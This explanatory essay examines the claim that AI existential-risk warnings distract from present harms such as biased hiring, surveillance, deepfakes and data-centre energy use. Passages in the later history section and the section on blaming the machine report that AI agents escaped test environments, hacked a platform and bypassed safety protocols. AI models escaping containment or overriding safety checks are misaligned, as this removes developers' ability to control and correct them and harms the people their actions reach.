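# The claim that AI safety concern is a smokescreen for the present harms of AI

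## What exactly is being claimed, and where did the claim come from?

AI safety is the work of preventing severe accidents, misuse or loss of control involving advanced AI. Many of the people who do it, and several heads of AI companies, warn of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Critics of the industry answer that such warnings draw attention, money and lawmaking away from harms AI already causes, and some add that companies want this to happen. The argument is at least ten years old, and the people having it often mean different things by it.

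The present harms come from AI systems already in use. They include discrimination in lending, hiring and the courts; surveillance; deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people); poor conditions for the workers who label data and filter outputs; and environmental damage. Some writers call these harms "near-term". *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) argues that this label is inaccurate, because bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future. The label can also make people who work on these harms sound short-sighted. The paper objects to "long-term risk" as well, because AI that people cannot control may do significant harm within a decade.

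Existential risk includes extinction and, in principle, a dystopia with no way out. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find that in practice both sides of the debate mostly argue about extinction, and that both switch between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" without defining the terms. They describe two scenarios. People could cause a disaster with AI by accident or malice, for instance by using it to design a pathogen, or an AI could pursue goals that conflict with human survival and resist correction. The second scenario usually presupposes human-level AI or superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. Both scenarios mainly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and therefore the few companies that train it.

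The words "existential" and "safety" are also disputed. Some researchers who study present harms use "existential" for anything that threatens a particular person or community. They also object when "safety" means only preventing extinction, because they consider a biased policing tool a safety problem for the people it is used on.

### Four claims under one name

Someone who calls AI safety a distraction may mean any of these:

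1. The distraction claim: talk of existential risk reduces the attention or resources that present harms get, whatever anyone intends.
2. The smokescreen claim: companies or their allies promote existential risk in order to avoid scrutiny of present harms.
3. The capture claim: companies use existential risk to steer regulation towards rules that suit them.
4. The falsity claim: the risk is not real, so any attention to it is wasted.

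Refuting one version of the claim does not refute the others, but few critics keep them apart. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument from newspapers and blogs, with a premise in four parts. Talk of existential risk raises hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies frame discussion around the future, and turns legislators towards AI that does not yet exist. Only the last two parts are about attention. The point about self-regulation concerns regulatory capture, and investment could rise without anyone neglecting present harms.

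The distraction claim is about how much attention, money and law-making each problem gets. Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Public policymaking from AI to decomputing* is a fairly pure example. It says policymakers overlook everyday injustices, such as poor access to social security or healthcare, in favour of "planetary scale fears". To support the claim, a critic has to show crowding out, in which a rise in what one problem gets causes a fall in what another gets. A company memo proving bad faith would not show this. Counts of news stories, grants and bills are relevant evidence, and so are experiments in which people read about extinction and then rate present harms. Trends alone are limited evidence, because a fall in interest in present harms may have some other cause, and even if interest in both problems grew together, present harms might have got more had nobody mentioned extinction.

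The smokescreen claim is about intent. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, has described warnings of existential risk as a diversion by the same people who put large sums into AI companies. Internal documents could support that, as could testimony from former staff or a pattern of executives warning in public and lobbying the other way in private. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, declines to guess what executives believe and argues that existential-risk talk is "highly convenient" for them regardless. It may well be, but that alone is weak evidence of intent, because a sincere warning can be convenient too.

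Some companies have found it convenient to play down existential risk instead. Swoboda and colleagues count Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, among those who say existential risk distracts from current problems. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, has said much the same. Safety advocates have also made the accusation in reverse. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* uses the word for bad evidence that helps to block AI safety measures, and compares it to the tobacco industry's meddling in medical research.

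Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, sees an attempt at it in OpenAI's wording. In the institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*, she points out that the company asks for rules on artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across most tasks) or on models above some threshold, "thus excluding everything that they already have out in commercial use". Evidence for or against this would come from bills, lobbying records, compliance costs and companies' positions on preemption (a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject).

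Critics make two different claims about regulatory capture. One is that companies want burdensome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford, and the other is that they want rules too narrow to cover current products. Bristow and colleagues list both, but a lobbying record that fits one will often count against the other. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) describes a route to capture that requires no talk of extinction, in which firms deploy technologies that look protective and thereby shape the terms on which regulators oversee them.

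The falsity claim, that the risk is not real, is a question for computer science and forecasting, and findings about motives can't settle it. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, names the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna as perhaps its most vocal proponents, for their 2025 book *The AI Con*. Such critics often use the word "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology, coined in 2021 for criticism that accepts and spreads exaggerated claims about a technology's power. Phillips replies that suspecting hype is no substitute for examining the evidence. If the risk is not real, attention to it is wasted, but that attention was not necessarily taken from present harms. Even if the risk is real, concern about it may still distract from present harms, and the question is then whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

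### Policy-washing and its relatives

A related complaint is that governments and companies respond to AI's harms with promises. Policy-washing here means presenting pledges, principles or summits as if they were effective regulation. The term has no settled meaning, and Wang and Feng (2026) use it differently in *Policywashing*, a study of 170 posts by Chinese companies on the social network Weibo. They found that firms borrowed a government slogan, the "craftsmanship spirit", largely to advertise their own products. Those firms were using the prestige of a real state policy, whereas critics in the AI dispute say there is little real policy behind the words.

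Writers on AI tend to use related terms for this, of which "ethics washing" is the closest. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) found that almost none of the ethics documents it covered were legally binding, and reports the worry that they are "window dressing" while unethical uses continue. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the charge from businesses to the military and some public administrations. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) uses "symbolic compliance" for voluntary promises to watermark AI-generated content, and Csernatoni (2024) calls the whole patchwork of summits, declarations and commitments a "governance spectacle".

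Both sides accuse others of "safety-washing". AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) applies the term to the British government's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. *Beware safety-washing*, a post on a forum where many safety advocates write, applies it to AI groups that only appear to take safety seriously.

The statement that closed the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 could be called policy-washing. Eighty-six countries signed it, and Dawn reported that it contained voluntary initiatives and no concrete commitment to regulate. That makes it weak, but whether it is policy-washing depends on whether the signatories pass it off as regulation.

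### From a blind spot to a public quarrel

The distraction claim appeared early, without the accusation of bad faith. Crawford and Calo (2016) published "There is a blind spot in AI research" in *Nature* that October. They had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI that year, and were worried that hospitals and courts were using AI with no agreed way of measuring its effects on people. Debate had meanwhile settled on thought experiments about a machine that takes over the world and a driverless car that must choose whom to hit.

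One of Crawford and Calo's examples was a model for predicting which pneumonia patients would develop complications. Doctors who followed it would have sent asthma patients home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The model had learned from records of people who needed further care, and asthma patients rarely appeared there because the hospital had always moved them straight to intensive care. Crawford and Calo wanted funders to pay for studies of AI in its social setting, and they did not accuse anyone of deliberately changing the subject.

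The economist Daron Acemoglu brought the argument to newspaper readers in July 2021 with *The AI we should fear is already here*, an opinion piece in the *Washington Post*. He told them to fear what AI is now instead of what it might become, and pointed to its effects on jobs, criminal justice and democracy. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that month in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, arguing that a technology can cause problems today and still cause others later. Acemoglu had also written that AI involved nothing close to true reasoning. His piece therefore combines the distraction claim with a judgement about the systems of 2021, and readers have to reassess that judgement for each generation of models.

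Two short texts in 2023 turned this into a public quarrel. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It eventually drew 31,810 signatures. Its first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, and the people who wrote that paper objected.

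Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) answered the letter within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as marking synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms: exploited workers and stolen data, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They were right that it left out labour and data, but they overstated the rest, since the signatories had asked whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", had objected to leaving decisions to unelected technology leaders, and wanted developers to be liable for the harm AI causes.

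Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter set out a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. Reuters noted that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence that placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The chief executive of Anthropic also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The executives' signatures made the smokescreen reading much easier to believe, because the statement asked nothing specific of them, whereas the pause letter had asked companies to stop doing something.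 The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that the world must also deal with harms people already feel, but the widely quoted statement does not mention those harms.

In June *Nature*, which had published Crawford and Calo's article, ran the editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that doomsday talk feeds an international race that benefits technology firms, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Price and Connelly (2023) replied the following month in *Nature and the Machines*. By the Bletchley summit in November, Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, was speaking of "complete industry capture" (AI Now Institute, *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited but Meaningful Progress*).

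Phillips recounts the events that revived the dispute in September 2026. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that some of their models had also escaped during testing. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, writing that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone and that "this is not a marketing stunt". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown.

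Critics also repeated the old replies. The British socialist writer Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public-relations game, combining the falsity claim with the smokescreen claim. Lennard found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. But the escapes had also just come to light, so sincere alarm would explain the timing about as well as cynicism. Sanders shared the alarm, so the left was now divided on the issue.

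### Two camps that do not quite exist

Reporters usually describe the dispute as a fight between two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics grew out of work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. AI safety goes back to problems in mid-twentieth-century control theory. But many of its current members came to it through effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with the resources available, or longtermism, roughly the view that people in the far future matter as much as people alive today.

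Bristow and colleagues criticize a caricature of the two sides. In it, ethics researchers care about inequality, see the causes as social and dismiss the recent excitement about AI as hype, while safety researchers care about extinction, see the causes as technical and think the excitement is justified. Both sides also have grievances. Some ethics researchers suffered professionally for pointing out harms, often at companies that now profess concern about extinction. Safety researchers complain that they get insults such as "fetish" instead of arguments.

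Some of the differences between AI safety and AI ethics are real. The deepest is probably over whether anyone will be able to build agents that nobody can control. People in AI safety generally expect that someone eventually will, while people in AI ethics mostly think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. This disagreement heavily affects how much money they think each problem deserves and whether they assume good faith in someone who warns of extinction. Their values differ too. Safety researchers lean towards helping the most people, including future people, and ethics researchers lean towards helping those who bear the heaviest burdens now.

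The division into two camps is too simple because people's opinions on other questions do not follow it. Researchers disagree about whether open models are dangerous, whether AI companies hold too much power and whether anyone can still change the technology's course, and they combine their answers in many ways. Open-source developers, security professionals and people outside the rich countries fit neither camp. Both camps want stronger regulation and doubt that companies take responsibility seriously.

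Many researchers have refused to choose between addressing AI's present harms and its future risks. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, insisted on talking about present harms as well. A self-described member of the safety community argued in Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* that the bigger threat to both sides is the technology industry's push to avoid regulation, on which it far outspends safety groups.

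It is hard to say how many researchers hold such mixed views. Bristow and colleagues believe that those who object to bridging the divide are a minority, but they offer no count, and they withheld some of their references because the subject is sensitive. They concede to the critics that talk of existential risk helps technology companies with publicity, recruitment, investment and regulators, so academics with no commercial stake may serve corporate interests without meaning to. Some ethics researchers want people in AI safety to acknowledge this before the two sides work together, whether or not the risk turns out to be real.

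## How serious are the present harms that are said to be neglected?

Both sides accept that AI already harms people. They disagree about whether those harms are neglected, which depends partly on how large they are. The evidence is good on some points, such as data centres' worldwide electricity use, but thin on others, such as how many job applicants software has rejected.

### How past decisions shape new ones

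Many tools that screen job applicants, borrowers or benefit claimants learn from records of earlier decisions. For hiring, a developer collects old applications and their outcomes, and an algorithm adjusts a formula until it predicts those outcomes as accurately as possible. The formula therefore predicts whom managers would hire, not necessarily who would do the job well. Suppose that managers hired 20% of applicants from one group and 10% of equally qualified applicants from another. If the records let the algorithm tell the groups apart, the most accurate formula gives the second group half the score. The tool can even exclude more of the second group than the managers did. If the employer interviews only people who score above 15%, nobody from that group gets an interview unless something else in their application raises their score.

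Deleting race or sex from the records often doesn't solve this, because a college, a gap in employment or a club membership can reveal the same information. The employer is also unlikely to notice the mistake, since it never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed. The pneumonia model that Crawford and Calo described had a similar gap in its records.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is an older example. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to pick out benefit applications that might contain errors or fraud, and foreign nationality counted against an applicant. Officials then examined those applications without knowing why the model had picked them. Many families had to repay years of benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, over mistakes as small as a missing signature. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents and brought down the government in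 January 2021. But the software was only part of the cause. The authority read Dutch law as requiring it to reclaim the whole benefit for a minor error, and officials also ran fraud investigations that did not depend on the model, so a fairer model would have spared only some of the families.

### What audits of language models find

Employers can now also use a general-purpose language model to judge applicants, without training anything on their own records. Such a model picks up human biases from the text it learns from, but its developer then trains it further to behave acceptably, which may change the direction of the bias.

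*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, with four pairs of fictitious candidates for each advertisement. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. Each model had to answer yes or no to whether each candidate should get a phone interview, which made 24,024 comparisons per model.

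GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap that an earlier field experiment found at large American firms, where people presumably made most of the decisions. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models in that test favoured women, one by 5.8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or sex.

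These results count against the common claim that AI simply repeats past prejudices, at least for this kind of model and this question. But most of the newer models still treated equally qualified people differently because of their names. The test was also artificial, since recruiters don't have to decide from a short profile and a one-word answer.

The direction of the bias seems to depend on the model's task. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions covering two sexes and six ethnic groups. All five gave the male versions higher salaries, by 0.98% to 2.82% on average. Part of the gap arose because the résumés described men with adjectives like "decisive" and women with adjectives like "empathetic". When the wording was the same for both, a male name, title and pronouns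 raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) also found that assertive language in a job advertisement lowered women's scores across six models that anyone can download, and that coded exclusionary language lowered the scores of non-white candidates. The main cause, however, was a label stating the candidate's sex or race, which real applications seldom contain. Telling a model to be fair does not reliably prevent bias. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which such instructions failed once the prompt contained realistic context, and the models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points.

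### The Workday case

None of these audits tested the commercial screening software that large employers buy, which outsiders can rarely examine. A lawsuit against Workday, one of the main suppliers, may reveal more. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's AI tools and that every one rejected him, sometimes within hours. The plaintiffs say more than 356 million applications went through Workday's recruiting product in 2024, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

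The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* allege much the same mechanism as in the hiring example above. They say Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, which Workday denies. According to a May 2025 court order, they also allege that one tool can detect which protected groups an employer disfavours and then recommend members of those groups less often. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, so software could in principle infer his race even without a field for it.

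Judge Rita Lin has rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but has let the plaintiffs argue that its tools have a disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately affects a protected group. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants to join a collective age-discrimination claim. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the standard for this approval is low and that courts examine the evidence more closely later. In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law, and a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports the company's reply that the claims are false and that its technology looks only at job qualifications. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported that in July Lin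 refused to let Workday appeal an earlier ruling while the case was still under way.

The plaintiffs asked in September for permission to sue on behalf of whole classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people. It also says that plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If that comparison holds up, it would count against the plaintiffs, but it rests on applicants' own declarations and Workday chose how to present it. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate,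 so the case is currently better evidence of how many people may be exposed to such software than of how many it has harmed.

### Electricity: one query and the total

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy. The IEA expected use to reach about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand and roughly what Japan consumes today. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported that the IEA's November 2026 outlook is slightly higher, at about 1,000 TWh.

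These totals include everything data centres do, from video streaming to payroll, but AI is the fastest-growing part. Electricity use at data centres built mainly for AI rose 50% in 2025, and the agency projects that it will triple between 2025 and 2030. Use by all data centres rose 17% in 2025, while overall electricity demand rose 3%, according to the IET, a British institution for engineers.

A single text query uses very little electricity. Google put the median for its Gemini assistant at 0.24 watt-hours in 2025, so 0.3 is a reasonable round figure. At that rate, someone who sends 50 queries a day would use about 5.5 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs an American household around a dollar. If a billion people did the same, they would use 5.5 TWh a year, just over 1% of what data centres used in 2025. The IEA similarly estimates that AI text queries would use less than 4 TWh a year if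 they replaced every conventional internet search.

But generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. If each of those billion people also gave an agent one task a day, at a thousand times the energy of a text query, the extra demand would be about 110 TWh a year, more than a fifth of what all data centres used in 2025. These figures exclude the energy used to train models. People who ask chatbots for recipes are therefore not to blame for the load, but the small amount of energy each recipe takes does not show that the total is harmless. Energy per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet total consumption has grown.

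Globally, the climate effect is real but fairly small. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would be about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector. The strain on particular places could be much greater. The IET reports that 140 proposed data centres in Britain could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand. Developers will not build all of them, but uncertainty about how many they will build makes it harder to plan the grid.

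### Bills and water

Whether data centres raise household bills depends on where they are. The IEA explains that if a grid has spare power stations, a large steady customer helps pay for them and prices can fall. If supply is tight, somebody has to build new plants and lines, and households may have to pay part of the cost. Regulators decide how much households pay.

American evidence fits both halves of this account. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, holds auctions to pay power plants for being available. Its independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the cost of the auction for 2025–26 to data centres, including some not yet built. Electricity customers across the region ultimately pay for this. But Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, found in 2025 that states where demand had grown fastest since 2019 tended to see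 smaller price rises, because more customers shared the fixed costs. The laboratory's data end in 2024, before much of the current building boom, so PJM's experience may be the better guide to what comes next on crowded grids, though it doesn't show that AI has raised bills everywhere.

Claims about water are less reliable. In 2023 a team led by Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, estimated that GPT-3 consumed half a litre of water for every 10 to 50 replies. Google's 2025 figure for a median Gemini text prompt is 0.26 millilitres, roughly 40 to 190 times less. Some of the difference comes from newer models and chips. Most of the rest arises because Ren's team included water that evaporates at the power stations supplying the data centre, while Google counted only water used for cooling on site. Both measures are legitimate, but people who quote them rarely say which one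 they are using.

Data centres use a modest amount of water nationally. Lawrence Berkeley estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, roughly what 600,000 Americans use at home, and about 12 times as much indirectly through power generation. But the national total is a poor guide to the effect on a dry county where one large site draws on the same aquifer as everyone else. Companies often keep figures for individual sites confidential, so local fears are hard to confirm or dismiss. Companies can cut water use by changing their cooling systems, but the systems that save water generally use more electricity.

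### Local opposition

The IEA now treats public acceptance as a constraint on building data centers, alongside shortages of chips and turbines. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks protests, counted $98 billion worth of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Lennard observed that by September 2026 opposition was growing in both parties. Residents object to noise, bills and the loss of farmland as well as to AI, so the opposition shows that people feel a burden, but not how large each part of it is.

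Air pollution is a more direct harm. Because grid connections are slow, some developers in the United States generate their own power from natural gas, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants worldwide by 2030. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, has sued over gas turbines that power xAI's data centres from Mississippi. According to Bot Mutiny, the US Justice Department has asked a judge to rule that the suit cannot proceed over the government's objection, citing national security and the military's use of xAI's model Grok. The government is using AI's military usefulness, not the risk of extinction, as a reason to set aside a complaint about a present harm.

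### Data work, surveillance and sexual deepfakes

Other present harms are harder to count. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could filter what its models produced. AI companies hire most such workers through contractors, and there is no reliable figure for how many people do this work or how many it has made ill.

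As for surveillance, the *Washington Post* found in January 2025 that American police had wrongly arrested at least eight people after a face-recognition match. That is a small number for a large country, but the true number may be higher because police departments often do not tell defendants that they used the software.

Sexual deepfakes have spread much faster. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, but the total would still be very large even if the estimate were far too high. Sexual deepfakes are probably the clearest case of a harm that barely existed a few years ago and that cheap generative AI has made common.

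### What became of the voluntary promises

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and eight more companies signed up that September. The commitments include testing models before release, protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model), helping people identify AI-generated content, and studying risks such as bias. Several of these concern present harms as well as future ones.

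*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the signatories, by then 16, on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. A zero means that the company had published no evidence of keeping the promise, though it may still have kept it. Companies have some reason not to disclose their security measures, but a promise that nobody outside can check gives the public little protection.

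The July 2023 text was also narrower than the publicity suggested, covering only generative models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. A company could have kept every promise as written without changing a product that people were already using. Myers West made a similar complaint about OpenAI's preferred thresholds, and the July 2023 text is some of the better evidence for that complaint.

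Promises about severe future risks have not fared much better. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that 16 companies agreed in May 2024 not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. They also agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would judge this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such a framework, including ten of the original 16. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), by a panel of independent experts, found that companies' implementation could be mixed. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credited five leading companies with fuller frameworks but said they had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who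 decides.

So the charge of policy-washing has a good deal of support, though the White House commitments were supposed to last only until regulation replaced them. The record fits the distraction claim less well. If governments and companies had been attending to future risks at the expense of present ones, we would expect their promises about future risks to be solid, but those are weak too.

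## How could warnings about superintelligence draw attention away from these harms?

Governments can evidently neglect AI's present harms without anyone warning them about extinction. The Dutch tax authority, for example, began scoring benefit applications in 2013, when few politicians had heard of superintelligence. Critics have suggested at least five ways the warnings could make such neglect worse, each of which depends on different assumptions about how people and institutions behave. Most of them would work even if everyone who warns of extinction were sincere.

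### Attention runs out

The simplest explanation is that attention is limited. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued this in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 response to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. They argue that governments pass a limited number of laws a year, researchers cannot study every risk, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves concern, so public discussion tends to converge on a few subjects. Once well-known scientists call the risk of extinction a global priority, it draws attention that would otherwise have gone to surveillance, biased decisions and the effects on workers. Richards and colleagues think most of the researchers raising the alarm are sincere and haven't considered this side effect.

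They compare the risk to an asteroid strike, a known threat to human survival. Societies spend little on preventing one because it is improbable and problems like climate change are more pressing. They also worry that rules written for superintelligence will suit other problems badly. Limits on the open release of models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but they could also hinder rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies. A researcher who has to fill in a questionnaire about extinction may spend less time checking whether a model amplifies social biases.

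Richards and colleagues argue that putting extinction first may hamper work on known harms, but that putting known harms first does not hamper efforts to prevent extinction. Although an hour spent on biased hiring is an hour not spent on superintelligence, they reason that an AI could destroy humanity only by passing through stages at which people could stop it. It would need control of weapons, for instance, or an automated economy that could supply its chips and electricity without human workers. Keeping AI out of weapons systems today, or helping the public to resist manipulation by chatbots, therefore also helps to prevent extinction. But they accept that some research on existential risk, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI, would be useful immediately, so the asymmetry is a matter of degree.

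This argument assumes that stories about extinction take attention from other AI stories rather than from unrelated news. An editor who makes room for a piece on superintelligence may drop one on biased hiring, or may drop one on football. Some readers drawn in by superintelligence may even go on to read about biased hiring, and Richards and colleagues concede that talk of rogue AI could usefully draw the public and policymakers to AI safety. If news coverage of bias and surveillance, or the number of bills about them, grew faster after extinction became a mainstream subject than before, that would be evidence against this argument.

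### Blaming the machine

Gebru worries that if people think of AI as something with a mind of its own, they will stop asking who built it and who failed to check it when it causes harm. Describing AI this way "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool", she said in an interview quoted in Pringle's *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a 'gold rush'* (2023). She imagined developers excusing themselves by saying that the tool is very powerful and nobody knows what it will do. Gebru and colleagues had already written, in their reply to the pause letter, that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders".

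Bender sees the same habit in everyday language. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, she objects to the phrase "AI is thirsty" because it is people who use the water to build and run their systems. Such phrases leave out the people and make the technology sound more impressive than it is.

In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna describe a Senate forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone present for their "p(doom)", the probability they would give to AI destroying humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna then turn to Detroit, where police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, because face-recognition software had matched her to a car thief who was not visibly pregnant. Somebody sold that software, somebody bought it, and officers decided to trust it, but the question about p(doom) leaves all of them out. Bender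 and Hanna also make the smokescreen claim, calling the language of p(doom) "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios", but their point about responsibility doesn't depend on that language being a ruse.

Fear of a machine doesn't obviously reduce the blame on its maker, though. In many common-law countries, someone who keeps a tiger is liable for the injuries it causes however careful they were, because tigers can't be reliably controlled. The pause letter warned of minds that people might not be able to control and also called for developers to be liable for harm. Researchers could test Gebru's explanation by giving people two accounts of the same accident, one in which an AI "decided" to do something and one in which a company released a faulty product, and asking who should pay. The explanation would be in doubt if the wording made no difference or if the first account led people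 to demand more from the company.

Critics also find it hard to avoid making AI models the subject of their sentences. In *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms*, Higdon (2026) writes that several companies' models "had bypassed safety protocols" and broken into networks. This wording is probably right. A sentence that named only the companies would omit that the models had gone beyond what their developers allowed, which is a large part of why the companies bear responsibility.

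### Who counts as an expert

*Nature*'s June 2023 editorial objected to executives and technologists dominating the debate to the exclusion of other communities. In a passage that the AI Now Institute reproduces, the editors quoted Amba Kak, who said that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation". If the main danger is a machine cleverer than any human, the people who know how to build one are the obvious people to consult, but if it is a benefits system that accuses innocent families, those families know a good deal that the engineers don't. The editors also argued that doomsday talk encourages an international race, which weakens the case for regulation.

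The people who dominate the discussion are also unlikely to suffer the harms it leaves out. Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist, observes in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* that most people in the technology industry do not have to worry that a biased algorithm will deny them a loan or parole. She thinks they should not lead public debates on ethics, because they lack the training and have a conflict of interest. The same press release presents a university partnership as a good example even though Amazon and Nvidia are investing in it, which suggests that it is hard to discuss AI without involving the industry. Gebru and colleagues want the immigrants, artists and gig workers affected by AI systems to have a say. They also distrust academics, many of whom depend on Silicon Valley for money.

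Price and Connelly answered *Nature* with the story of the space shuttle Challenger. In January 1986 Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, a NASA contractor, argued for hours that it was too dangerous to launch in freezing weather because the rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail. NASA officials were scornful, Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, and the launch killed all seven crew members. Price and Connelly conclude that institutions should listen to technical experts, especially when the news is unwelcome, and they think *Nature* was irresponsible to dismiss leading AI scientists as fearmongers. They admit that the parallel is imperfect, since Boisjoly's team had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has yet built the AI that the scientists are warning about. An engineer who can predict when a seal will fail has no special insight into whom a lending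 model will turn down, so Price and Connelly's argument supports listening to AI scientists about extinction but doesn't show that they should run the whole debate.

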